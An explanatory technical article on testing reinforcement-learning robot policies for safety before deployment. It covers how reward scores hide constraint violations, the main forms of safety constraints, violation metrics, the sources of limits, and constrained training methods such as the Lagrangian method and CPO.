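# Constraint satisfaction and safety testing of reinforcement-learning robot policies before deployment on real robots

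## Why a high reward score does not show that a robot policy is safe

A robot policy is a function that turns what the robot senses into its next action. Engineers used to write policies by hand from the equations of the robot's motion. Many now use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts the policy to increase the total. Robots trained this way can climb stairs, get up after a fall and lift boxes. Researchers usually judge a policy by the reward it collects or the share of tasks it completes. Neither measure shows whether the robot will overload a joint, drop what it carries or fall on somebody, so researchers need to measure those risks separately.

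### From observation to motor torque

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot, ANYmal, to follow speed commands across slopes, stairs and obstacles. Fifty times a second, the policy receives the robot's velocity, the direction of gravity, the joints' positions and speeds, its own previous action and 108 measurements of the ground nearby, and outputs a desired position for each joint. An episode lasts at most 20 seconds, or 1,000 decisions, and ends early if the robot's trunk touches anything.

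A policy for a robot arm works the same way with different inputs. In *GS-Playground* (2026), which presents a robot simulator of that name, the arm must pick a cube off a table and lift it to a target position. The policy receives two camera images, the joint and gripper positions, and the target position. It outputs six joint positions and one gripper position.

One run from a starting state to the end of the episode is a rollout. The return is the sum of the rewards in it, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less:

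$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over all the rollouts that policy could produce. The discount can be steep. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) found that $\gamma = 0.97$ helped on simple walking tasks. With that value and fifty decisions a second, a penalty two seconds ahead counts for less than 5% as much as an immediate one.

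The policy does not command the motors directly. In the arrangement that *GS-Playground* sets out for its walking robots, the action $a$ shifts each joint's target away from a default posture, $q^{*} = q_0 + k_a a$, and a proportional-derivative (PD) controller turns the target into a torque:

$$\tau = k_p (q^{*} - q) - k_d \dot{q}$$

The joint's current position is $q$ and its speed is $\dot{q}$. The first term pulls the joint toward its target like a spring, and the second slows it like a damper. With an illustrative gain $k_p$ of 50 newton-metres per radian, a target 0.4 radians ahead of a stationary joint produces a torque of 20 N·m. A target 2 radians ahead produces 100 N·m, which may be more than the gearbox can withstand.

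This formula does not limit the torque or keep the joint within its range, so some engineers add these limits outside the reward. In *Towards bridging the gap* (2025), a paper on legged robots, the control software adjusts any target near a joint's hard limit so that the spring term no longer pushes the joint into the limit, though a fast-moving joint can still coast into the stop. Seo and colleagues derive bounds on the actions from each joint's range, but they advise removing the bounds if the robot can't produce enough torque with them. A policy sometimes gets enough force by setting a target far outside the joint's range.

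### Training in simulation, and training by imitation

Almost all the trial and error happens in simulation. *Isaac Lab* (2025), NVIDIA's account of its simulation framework, explains that data from physical robots is slow and expensive to gather, and that high-speed collisions or hardware faults are dangerous to stage. Simulation is also fast because one graphics processor can run thousands of robots side by side. Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 copies of ANYmal for 1,500 policy updates, with 24 steps per robot between updates. This gave each copy 12 minutes of simulated walking, or about 34 days across all copies, in under 20 minutes of real time.

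A policy trained in only one simulated environment tends to fail in the real world, and the difference between its behaviour in the two is called the sim-to-real gap. The standard remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings during training so that the policy learns to tolerate the differences. Rudin and colleagues gave each robot a random friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to the observations, and pushed the robot every 10 seconds, changing its speed by up to 1 m/s. Later work randomises more. *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026), on a humanoid, scales the joints' maximum torque and maximum speed by factors between 0.5 and 1.5. For the robot arm, *GS-Playground* moves the cameras by up to 2 cm, tilts them by up to 5°, and varies the cube's starting position and the brightness of the images.

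Vision-language-action (VLA) models are policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. Most of them learn by imitation, without a reward. *RL$^2$-VLA* (2026) formulates this training as maximising the log-likelihood of the actions in a large set of recorded demonstrations, given the robot's observations and instruction. According to *VLA-RFT* (2025), small deviations from the demonstrations carry the robot into unfamiliar states, where the errors grow. Developers therefore often refine a VLA model by reinforcement learning, and the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) describes several methods in which the reward depends only on whether the task succeeds. An arm that slams a cup onto the shelf then receives the same reward as one that sets it down gently. In *SafeStage* (2026), a test of four VLA policies, 23.90% of all rollouts completed the task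 but broke a safety requirement.

The two kinds of training are also used together. In *AGILE*, Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a humanoid's arm by reinforcement learning, recorded 100 successful rollouts in simulation and fine-tuned a vision-language-action model (VLA) on them. The VLA then succeeded in 90% of 100 simulated test cases. If such recordings are selected only for success, the new model is also trained to copy any rough handling in them.

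### Violations that better performance can pay for

Return is a poor guide to safety because it adds safety penalties to performance terms, averages over episodes, and reflects only the conditions the simulator generates.

A policy's return adds its task reward and its penalties into one number, so better task performance can offset safety violations. Suppose policy A earns 100 points for following its speed commands and never breaks a limit. Policy B follows them slightly better and earns 104, but exceeds a joint limit three times, at a penalty of 1 point each, so its return is 101. Because training maximizes the return, it will move towards B whenever it can reach both. Someone who sees only the 101 cannot tell B from a policy that earned 101 without any violations.

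With a higher penalty, a policy needs more reward to offset each violation, but it can still offset them. At 2 points per violation, B falls to 98 and A wins, but a policy that earns 107 for tracking with the same three violations is back at 101. A penalty large enough to outweigh any possible gain causes problems in training. *Towards bridging the gap* reports that large penalties early on can stall the discovery of a gait. Zhao and colleagues describe a worse outcome, in which continuing is penalised so heavily that the policy does better by ending the episode at once, and episodes shrink to almost nothing. Seo and colleagues start with low penalties and raise them as the robot learns to stay up. This helps training, but the same behaviour then earns a different return early in a run than it does later.

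Real reward functions contain far more terms than the example. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) note in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* that walking controllers often have more than ten, that hardware limits enter only as soft penalties, and that tuning the weights often takes months. Rudin and colleagues use nine terms. Tracking the commanded linear velocity has a weight of 1, and each collision of a knee or shank has a weight of 0.001. Their tracking term is $\exp(-e^2/0.25)$, where $e$ is the speed error in metres per second, so one collision during one time step lowers the reward about as much as raising the speed error from 0 to 1.6 cm/s. Their table of reward terms has none for joint position limits.

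Even when a reward includes a joint-limit penalty, the penalty may not start at the limit itself. In *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025), it starts at 90% of the joint's range and grows linearly from there, so the return does not change abruptly when the joint passes 100%. The penalty's weight is 1 for the four-legged robot and 10 for the humanoid, so the same overrun reduces the humanoid's return by ten times as much.

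Tuning the penalty weights can still produce a well-behaved robot, and Rudin and colleagues report that it gave them a policy that respected all their constraints. But someone has to check the constraints to establish this, because the total reward does not show whether a policy meets them. Published curves may not even show the total. For walking, Seo and colleagues plot only the reward for tracking linear velocity, and on such a plot policy B would score 104 and policy A 100. Performance terms dominate these rewards so heavily that even driving a policy's reward down does not reliably make the robot fall, as Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*.

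### An average over simulated conditions

Averaging rewards over many episodes hides rare events. If a policy scores 100 in 999 episodes and 0 in one, in which the robot topples onto a bystander, its mean score is 99.9. A policy that walks slightly too slowly and scores 99.9 every time has the same mean. A fall late in an episode lowers the mean even less. If the only penalty for falling is that the episode ends, a robot that falls after 19 seconds of a 20-second episode loses only about a twentieth of the available reward.

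Averages can also hide common faults. Test commands usually vary at random, and Zhao and colleagues argue that mean performance under random commands makes joint-limit violations and jerky motion hard to diagnose. They add scripted tests in which every simulated robot receives the same sequence of commands, and they count limit violations for each joint. In tests of a humanoid that walks at varying heights, they observed that policies which persistently violated joint limits reliably failed to transfer even to a second simulator. They give no violation counts to support this observation, so it is best treated as practical experience from one task.

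A reward score reflects only the conditions that someone chose to include in the episodes. If friction in training ranges from 0.5 to 1.25, the policy's behavior on a floor with a coefficient of 0.2 has no effect on the score. The simulator's errors also affect the score. *GS-Playground* reports a test in which a simulated arm grips a cube, a ball or a bottle and shakes it hard. With the shorter of two time steps, the default version of MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, kept hold of the object in 0 of 90 trials, Isaac Sim and Genesis in 60, and GS-Playground's own engine in 90. The measured drop rate therefore ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the simulator. The comparison comes from the developers of the winning engine and has no physical arm as a reference, so it shows that simulators disagree but not which one is right.

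The cube-lifting task was tested on a real arm, using policies trained by the same procedure in four simulators. The policy trained in GS-Playground succeeded in 18 of 20 real trials, while those trained in the other three simulators succeeded in none of their 20. The developers attribute the failures to how the rendered images looked. Across three imitation-learning methods and four tasks, they also found a correlation of 0.89 between success rates in simulation and in reality, so simulation can still be informative. But that correlation covers only success, and a simulator could predict success well while getting contact forces badly wrong.

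### What can come to harm

Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article by four robotics researchers, lists three things a robot must not damage: itself, its surroundings and the people near it. Each faces hazards that instruments or a simulator can measure.

| At risk | Walking robot | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | Impact force on the trunk in a fall | Joint torque above the permitted maximum |
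| Objects | Knee or shank striking the surroundings | Tilt of a held object while the arm carries it |
| People | Force on a person whom the robot walks into or falls on | Force on a person whom the arm strikes or presses |

For legged robots, Shi and colleagues count a fall or a collision of the trunk as failure, because the trunk carries most of the weight and the sensors. For arms, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, set limits of 87 N·m for joint torque, 15° for tilt (a stand-in for spilling) and 200 N for contact force. They adapted the force limit from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for contact between robots and people. But their simulated scenes contain no people, and they apply the limit to contact with furniture and objects, so staying under it does not show that a policy can touch a person safely.

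### Safety of the finished policy

"Safe reinforcement learning" can mean two things, one of which is safety during training. A learning robot explores partly at random, and according to Robohub, random actions on real hardware may violate constraints and often end in a major system failure. In a simulator, the same mistake only requires a reset, which is why Kim and colleagues write that safe exploration is not important when the robot trains there.

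Safety during training does not guarantee that the finished policy is safe, or the reverse. A policy that fell many thousands of times in simulation may walk safely afterwards, while one that learned without a single violation may encounter a floor, a load or a person that its training never included. Testing before deployment concerns the finished policy, and the stakes are highest when nothing checks the policy's outputs before they reach the motors. When Rudin and colleagues moved their controller to the physical ANYmal robot, they sent its outputs straight to the motors without additional filtering or "constraint satisfaction checks". The robot's terrain map was worse than the simulated one, mainly at high speed, and they lowered the maximum commanded speed to 0.6 m/s.

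## How safety constraints are written down and violations measured

A safety constraint for a robot consists of a measurable signal (such as the torque in a joint), a limit on that signal, and a rule for deciding from one run or thousands whether the robot passed. Some rules allow a few violations per run and others allow none, so two testers who apply the same torque limit to the same robot can disagree about whether it passed.

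### Two runs with the same cost

An invented example shows how the rules differ. A joint has a torque cap of 87 N·m, and the policy makes 50 decisions a second in runs of 500 steps, or 10 seconds. In the first run, the torque exceeds the cap for five steps in a row, at 95, 110, 120, 108 and 92 N·m. In the second, it exceeds the cap on five scattered steps, at 88 N·m each time. The robot completes its task in both runs.

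Researchers record violations as a cost signal separate from the reward. The simplest cost $c_t$ is 1 on every step above the limit and 0 otherwise. The total for the episode, $C = \sum_t c_t$, is then 5 for both traces. If the cost is instead the excess torque in newton-metres, trace one totals 90 and trace two totals 5. Counting steps means the tester doesn't have to judge how bad an overrun is, but it discards the size of the overrun.

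A torque cap is easy to check because a program only has to compare two numbers. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such constraints explicit. Implicit constraints have no accurate formula, so a program must learn a function that estimates whether an action is acceptable in a given situation. Keeping a stack of plates from toppling may be an implicit constraint. Tests of implicit constraints are only as accurate as the learned function.

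### Four forms of constraint

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which the mathematician Eitan Altman described in 1999, puts a budget $d$ on the expected total cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma_c^{t} c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma_c$ is a separate discount factor for the cost. A robot with several limits has a cost and a budget for each. According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024), this form is popular because the cost has the same mathematical structure as the return, so existing theory and algorithms carry over.

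Better performance can offset a penalty inside the reward, but no amount of reward makes an expected cost above the budget $d$ acceptable. The constraint does not penalize violations while the expected cost stays below that budget. With a budget of 25, a policy that always produced trace one would pass, and so would a policy that violated the cap five times as often.

Discounting further reduces the weight of late violations. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, five violating steps at the start of an episode add 4.9 to the total cost, while the same five steps starting at step 400 add 0.09, although the damage to the gearbox is the same. Discounting can help an algorithm learn, but a tester has no reason to use it, so all the costs below are undiscounted sums.

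A second form of constraint bounds the probability that a rollout contains any violation at all. If $x_t$ is the signal and $L$ its limit, the constraint is

$$\Pr\big(x_t > L \text{ for at least one } t\big) \le \delta$$

Wachi and colleagues call this a joint chance constraint. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) state the same condition in terms of safety: the robot must stay within a set of safe states for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. The constraint suits events such as collisions, where the first one does the damage.

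The literature seems to disagree about how this form relates to a cost budget. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the cumulative constraint as the more lenient of the two. The survey by Wachi and colleagues describes a cumulative constraint as a conservative, meaning stricter, substitute for the chance constraint. Both can be right, because the answer depends on the budget. Let $N$ be the number of violating steps in a rollout. Any rollout with a violation has $N \ge 1$, and no rollout has more than $T$ violating steps, so

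$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[N] \;\le\; T \cdot \Pr(N \ge 1)$$

The left-hand inequality means that a budget of 0.05 violating steps per rollout guarantees a violation probability of at most 5%. This budget can be stricter than necessary. If violations always come in runs of five steps, it allows them in only 1% of rollouts. A budget of 25 violating steps does not limit the probability at all, since every rollout could contain a violation.

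*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) rewrites the chance constraint as a requirement to be safe on average, and notes that this is necessary for safety but not sufficient. For example, a policy can be safe on 99% of steps and still violate a limit in every rollout. The paper therefore tightens the requirement by a margin, which preserves the original guarantee up to a chosen time horizon.

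A third form requires $x_t \le L$ at every step, with probability 1. The limit can vary over time, so an arm could have a lower speed limit whenever a person is nearby. One weaker version requires only that the expected value of the signal stay below the limit at each step. If the torque at step 100 is 75 N·m in nine rollouts out of ten and 125 N·m in the tenth, its expected value is 80 N·m, which meets a cap of 87 N·m even though a tenth of the rollouts exceed it by 38 N·m.

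Another version limits the expected value of the largest cost in the episode. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses it because a maximum can be rewritten as a sum, which standard algorithms can handle. The method tracks the largest cost so far and adds only the increase at each step. In trace one, the excess torque is 8, 23, 33, 21 and 5 N·m, so the increases are 8, 15, 10, 0 and 0, which add up to the peak excess of 33. Because the limit applies to an average over rollouts, only a limit of zero ensures that every rollout is clean. If one rollout in ten resembles trace one and the rest are clean, the expected maximum is 3.3 N·m, and a limit of 5 N·m would accept the policy.

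Zhao, Chen and colleagues also show that a policy which meets a limit on the expected cost of every step meets a matching CMDP budget, but the reverse is not true. If the expected excess torque is at most 1 N·m on each of 500 steps, the expected total excess is at most 500 N·m. The same total can also come from five steps at 187 N·m, each 100 N·m over the 87 N·m cap.

The fourth form looks at the tail of the cost distribution, meaning the worst rollouts. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, give the two standard definitions. The value at risk is the cost that only a share $\alpha$ of rollouts exceed, and the conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost from that point upwards:

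$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = F^{-1}(1-\alpha), \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,C \mid C \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)\,\big] \le d$$

Here $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the episode cost. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the constraint limits the average cost of the worst 1% of rollouts.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why limiting the mean cost is not enough. If costs are spread evenly around a mean of 24, the policy meets a budget of 25, yet nearly half of the rollouts may exceed it. Their constraint instead limits a quantile, so that at least a share $\mu$ of rollouts have a cost of at most $d$. It does not limit the costs of the remaining rollouts, which could be 26 or 500 when $d = 25$, whereas CVaR takes the size of those costs into account.

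The difficulty with tails is that they contain little data. The worst 1% of 1,000 rollouts is 10 rollouts. Gao and colleagues therefore fit a curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the amounts $z$ by which the largest costs exceed a threshold:

$$H(z) = 1 - \Big(1 + \frac{\xi z}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}, \qquad \xi \ne 0$$

The parameter $\sigma$ sets the spread, and $\xi$ determines how slowly large values become rare. This curve matched the tail of cost samples from a simulated environment better than a normal distribution did. The theorem behind it holds only as the threshold becomes very high, and no curve can account for a kind of accident that never occurred in the data.

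The table applies all four forms to three invented policies, each with 500-step rollouts and a cost of 1 per violating step.

| Behaviour | Expected cost (budget 25) | Rollouts with any violation (limit 5%) | Mean cost of the worst 1% (limit 25) | Limit at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 violating steps in every rollout | 5, met | 100%, broken | 5, met | Broken |
| 500 violating steps in 4% of rollouts, none in the rest | 20, met | 4%, met | 500, broken | Broken |
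| 1 violating step in 2% of rollouts, none in the rest | 0.02, met | 2%, met | 1, met | Broken |

All three policies meet the CMDP budget, including one that violates the limit in every rollout and one that violates it at every step of an occasional rollout. In 500-step episodes, a policy that meets the 5% limit cannot exceed the budget of 25, because $500 \times 0.05 = 25$. In 1,000-step episodes it can, since a policy that is in violation at every step of 4% of its rollouts would have an expected cost of 40.

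A policy whose rollouts all look like trace one belongs in the first row, and so does a policy whose rollouts all look like trace two. A cost that counts steps cannot distinguish the two policies under any of the four forms, so a tester who cares about the difference also has to measure something else.

### Counting violations and timing them

The most obvious measure is violations per second, but it depends on what counts as one violation. If each violating step counts, both traces have 0.5 violations per second. If each unbroken stretch above the cap counts once, trace one has 0.1 per second and trace two has 0.5, so trace two looks five times worse even though it is milder.

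Step counts also depend on how often the robot logs its data. Trace one spends a tenth of a second above the cap, which is five steps at 50 Hz but 20 steps at 200 Hz, so a budget of 25 steps is much tighter at the faster rate. The share of time in violation avoids this problem and is 1% for both traces at either rate, provided that the log is fast enough to catch the peaks. Eckel and colleagues describe a related measure, the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of steps. Because it describes the learning process, it should not be used as the finished policy's violation rate.

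To separate long violations from scattered ones, Eckel and colleagues propose the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each rollout $i$ in a batch $D$, let $m_i$ be the longest unbroken run of violating steps and $n_i$ the length of the rollout. EMCC takes the worst ratio in each batch and averages over batches:

$$\mathrm{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\max_{i \in D} \frac{m_i}{n_i}\Big]$$

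The paper illustrates the measure with two paths through a forbidden zone. Their total costs are similar, but one path stays inside for eight steps in a row and the other for at most three. In the torque example, the ratio is 0.01 (5/500) for trace one and 0.002 (1/500) for trace two.

Eckel and colleagues designed EMCC to compare algorithms during training. A tester can also apply the formula to a finished policy, but the maximum over a batch tends to rise with batch size, so a comparison needs batches of equal size. Dividing by rollout length also inflates the scores of short rollouts. A five-step violation scores 0.01 in a full 500-step episode but 0.1 in an episode that ends in a fall after 50 steps. Reporting the longest violation in seconds as well removes this ambiguity.

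EMCC is based on the assumption that a long violation does more harm than several short ones. This is plausible for an overheating motor or a gripper pressing on somebody's hand, but less convincing for an impact, where a single control step can do all the damage. Fan and colleagues found that contact forces in simulated arm tasks usually exceeded the limit for only one to four control steps, so the size of those violations is more informative than their duration.

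Some testers ignore very short violations because a single reading may be noise or a simulator artefact. If a violation must last two consecutive steps to count, trace two contains none. When Fan and colleagues applied this rule to contact force, it removed 64% of the force violations in their tabletop tasks and 30% in their kitchen tasks. A violation rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the minimum duration used.

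### Measuring how far past the limit the robot went

Peak excess is the largest amount by which the signal passes its limit. It is 33 N·m for trace one and 1 N·m for trace two. If the signal never passes its limit, the peak excess is zero, so a run that peaked at 86 N·m gets the same value as one that peaked at 20 N·m.

Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a formal language for conditions on signals over time, retains that information. The torque cap in STL reads

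$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\,\big(x_t < 87\big)$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times in the interval". A run either satisfies the formula or does not, but STL also assigns it a number, the robustness $\rho$. For an upper limit, the margin at each step is $L - x_t$, and the robustness of the whole run is the smallest margin:

$$\rho = \min_{t}\,(L - x_t)$$

Trace one has a robustness of −33 N·m and trace two has −1 N·m. A run that peaked at 86 N·m would have +1 N·m, so the tester could see that it came close to violating the limit.

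When an STL formula requires two conditions to hold, its robustness is the smaller of their values, or the larger if either condition is enough. For "if $a$, then $b$", the robustness is $\max(-\rho_a, \rho_b)$. Fan and colleagues use this last rule to require that an object's tilt stay below 15° while the arm carries it. They represent "in transport" as a signal that is 1 when the arm is carrying the object and 0 otherwise, with a threshold of 0.5. When an object lies on the table at 40°, the rule gives $\max(0.5, -25) = 0.5$, and the positive value correctly indicates no violation.

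When the arm carries the object at 40°, however, the rule gives $\max(-0.5, -25) = -0.5$. The negative sign correctly indicates a violation, but the value doesn't reflect the 25° overrun. Combining limits with different units creates a similar problem, because the smaller of −33 N·m and −10° is −33 only because of the units chosen. The sign of a combined robustness is reliable, but to measure the size of a violation, a tester should examine each limit separately, and only over the steps on which it applies.

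Fan and colleagues put different limits on a common scale with a severity score. Each limit $L$ gets a severe anchor $A$, a value at which the violation is clearly serious, and the score is the peak excess as a fraction of the distance between them, capped at 1:

$$\text{severity} = \min\!\Big(1,\; \frac{\text{peak excess}}{A - L}\Big)$$

The joint's anchor is 174 N·m, twice its limit of 87 N·m. Trace one scores 33/87, or 0.38, and trace two scores 1/87, or 0.01. A run that stays within the limit scores 0. Violations with no meaningful size, such as the arm touching itself, score 1.

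The score depends heavily on the anchor. If the tester had chosen an anchor of 130 N·m, trace one would have scored 0.77. The paper acknowledges that equal scores on different limits do not mean equal harm, so a torque violation and a cup-tilt violation that both score 0.38 may not be equally harmful. Because scores are capped at 1, torques of 174 N·m and 500 N·m receive the same score.

The benchmark rates a policy by taking the worst score in each rollout and averaging over all rollouts, including safe ones. An average of 0.1 can therefore mean that one rollout in ten reached the severe anchor or that every rollout went slightly past a limit. Reporting both the share of unsafe rollouts and their mean severity distinguishes the two cases.

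The success-but-unsafe rate links safety to the task. It is the share of all rollouts that complete the task and violate at least one limit:

$$\text{SBU} = \Pr(\text{success and violation})$$

Suppose that 60 of 100 rollouts succeed and 15 of those 60 contain a violation. The success-but-unsafe rate is 15% of all rollouts, while the share of successes that are unsafe is 15/60, or 25%. A policy can also achieve a low success-but-unsafe rate by rarely succeeding. If it succeeds in only 10 of 100 rollouts and violates a limit in all 10, its rate is 10%, which is lower than 15% even though every success was unsafe. The rate also excludes violations during failed rollouts, which can be serious. For example, a robot that drops its load on someone has usually failed at its task too. A full account therefore also needs the success rate and the share of all rollouts without a violation.

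For the two torque traces, the measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Trace one | Trace two |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, with a budget of 25 | 5, met | 5, met |
| Violating steps per second | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unbroken violations per second | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Share of time in violation | 1% | 1% |
| Longest unbroken violation | 5 steps (0.1 s) | 1 step (0.02 s) |
| Longest violation as a share of the episode | 0.01 | 0.002 |
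| Peak excess | 33 N·m | 1 N·m |
| STL robustness | −33 N·m | −1 N·m |
| Severity | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Counts as success-but-unsafe | Yes | Yes |

No single row is enough. Reporting the violation rate, peak excess and longest duration takes three numbers per limit, and from them an engineer could tell that trace one needs attention and that trace two might pass with a slightly stronger gearbox.

### Where the limits come from

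Some limits come from the manufacturer. The cap of 87 N·m is the torque limit for the first four joints of the Franka Panda, a common research arm. Its wrist joints have a limit of 12 N·m. Fan and colleagues apply the 87 N·m cap to whichever joint has the highest torque, and they note that this is lenient for the wrist. A wrist joint could carry 60 N·m, five times its rating, without registering a violation. Torque never exceeded the cap in their tests, but this is weak evidence that the wrist joints stayed within their own limit. Adding a separate limit for each joint would take very little effort.

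Limits on contact with people are based on what the human body can tolerate before pain or injury. Tolerance differs between body parts, so ISO/TS 15066 gives force limits by body region. It allows twice as much force in a brief impact as in sustained pressing. Fan and colleagues use the same factor of two to set their severe anchor for contact force at 400 N, twice the 200 N limit. They call this a heuristic because the specification defines the factor for contact with people.

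Other limits come from the task. Besides its 15° limit on tilt, the same benchmark allows a neighbouring object to move by 5 mm before a touch counts as a push, and a held object to slip by 2 cm before it counts as a failing grip. These numbers are conventions, and a full cup would need a stricter tilt limit than a half-empty one. The choice of limit can change the result a great deal. In simulated kitchen tasks, an average of 26% of rollouts were free of violations with a contact limit of 100 N, 49% with 200 N and 77% with 500 N.

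A limit also has to fit the signal it applies to. Fan and colleagues tried adding a limit on the twisting load that contact puts on any part of the robot, and reused 87 N·m, which is a rating for joint torque. The code worked at once, and the new limit caught violations that the others had missed. But nothing in the datasheet justifies applying that rating to an external load on an arbitrary part of the arm. They had no defensible source for the number, so they left the limit out of the score.

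A tester must not derive a safety limit from the policy under test. If the torque limit were set at the level a policy stays below 99% of the time, every policy would show violations on 1% of steps. A gentle policy might receive a limit of 70 N·m and a rough one a limit of 110 N·m, and retraining the robot to move more violently would only raise the limit. Adjusting a limit after seeing the results has a milder version of the same effect, because the tester can always find a value at which a favoured policy passes. Fan and colleagues require every limit to come from a physical reference, a safety standard, a hardware rating or an earlier benchmark, and they fix the limits before they evaluate any policy.

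### When the task requires the motion

Some tasks require breaking a limit that makes sense for other tasks. Putting a wine bottle into a rack means tilting it by about 60°, so every success would violate a 15° tilt limit. Opening a drawer moves an object that the robot would otherwise be expected to leave undisturbed. A walking robot that gets up after a fall starts with its trunk on the floor, which many walking tests count as a failure. Applying such limits to these tasks adds violations that no successful policy could avoid, which can hide the violations that matter.

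Fan and colleagues switch a limit off when the task requires the robot to exceed it or when the thing it protects is absent, as with a spill limit for a sealed carton. The decision is based on labels for the task and the object, and is the same for every policy. If the simulator doesn't record the necessary signal, the limit is also left out, and the result should appear as "not measured" rather than as zero violations.

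The benchmark drops the tilt limit for the entire task because the bottle needs to tilt at the rack. But a robot that carries the bottle across the room at 60° may still spill the wine, and the paper acknowledges that such exclusions can miss violations in other phases. An "if, then" condition in STL can confine the exception to the moment of insertion. A wider limit during insertion, such as 75°, would keep some protection.

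It can also be unclear whether the task requires the violation. In one simulated kitchen task, moving an item from a drawer to the counter, every successful rollout of every policy broke a limit. Perhaps the task cannot be done otherwise, or perhaps all the policies share an avoidable fault. Fan and colleagues point out that one cannot tell which from the numbers alone. A demonstration by a careful human operator would help, since a single success within the limits would prove that the violation is avoidable.

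These exceptions make sense only for limits that come from the task. A job that needs 100 N·m doesn't make a gearbox rated for 87 N·m any stronger, and a person's hand is just as fragile when the arm has to reach past it. If a task requires the robot to exceed a hardware or injury limit, engineers need to choose a different robot or a different task.

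## What training under constraints guarantees

Engineers can build a robot's limits into training as well as test for them afterwards. Several algorithms search for the policy with the highest return among those that meet a constraint. Their guarantees hold only up to an approximation error and usually apply to an average over simulated rollouts, so a policy can satisfy the guarantee and still break a limit in every run.

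### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method subtracts the cost from the return after multiplying it by a weight $\lambda$, and it changes the weight as training proceeds. After each batch of rollouts, the algorithm compares the policy's average cost $J_C(\pi)$ with the budget $d$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the weight changes. While the policy's cost exceeds the budget, the weight rises and violations are penalized more heavily. When the cost drops below the budget, the weight falls. The engineer therefore chooses a budget instead of guessing the right penalty.

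In the earlier example, policy A earns 100 points for tracking and never breaks a limit, while policy B earns 104 and breaks a limit three times. Suppose the budget is one violation per rollout and $\eta$ is 0.1. With $\lambda$ at 0, training favours B. B is 2 over budget, so each update adds 0.2 to $\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ passes 4/3, the penalty for B's three violations exceeds the 4 extra points it earns, and training moves to A. A is 1 under budget, so each update now subtracts 0.1 from $\lambda$ until B scores higher again. If the policy could switch instantly, it would spend a third of the updates at B and two thirds at A, averaging exactly one violation per rollout over training.

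That average meets the budget, but the developer deploys one saved policy. If training stops on B, the robot breaks its limit three times as often as the budget allows. Real policies change gradually, so the swings are less clean, but they do occur. Gao and colleagues describe a variant, PID Lagrangian, designed to damp overshoot and oscillation. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) lists unstable training among the method's drawbacks.

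### Small steps with a predicted cost

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, aims to keep every intermediate policy within the budget. It predicts the cost of each update before making it. Starting from the current policy $\pi_k$, it solves

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[A_R(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le d, \quad D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

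The advantage $A_R$ is how much more reward action $a$ brings in state $s$ than the current policy's average there, and $A_C$ is the same quantity for cost. $D$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and its upper limit $\delta$ defines the trust region. If the current policy's cost is 20 and the budget is 25, the algorithm accepts only updates that it predicts will raise the cost by at most 5.

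The prediction is imperfect because it uses the states that the old policy visited. A new policy might lean further into a turn and reach states where violations are more common. Small steps limit this error, and the guarantee bounds it:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

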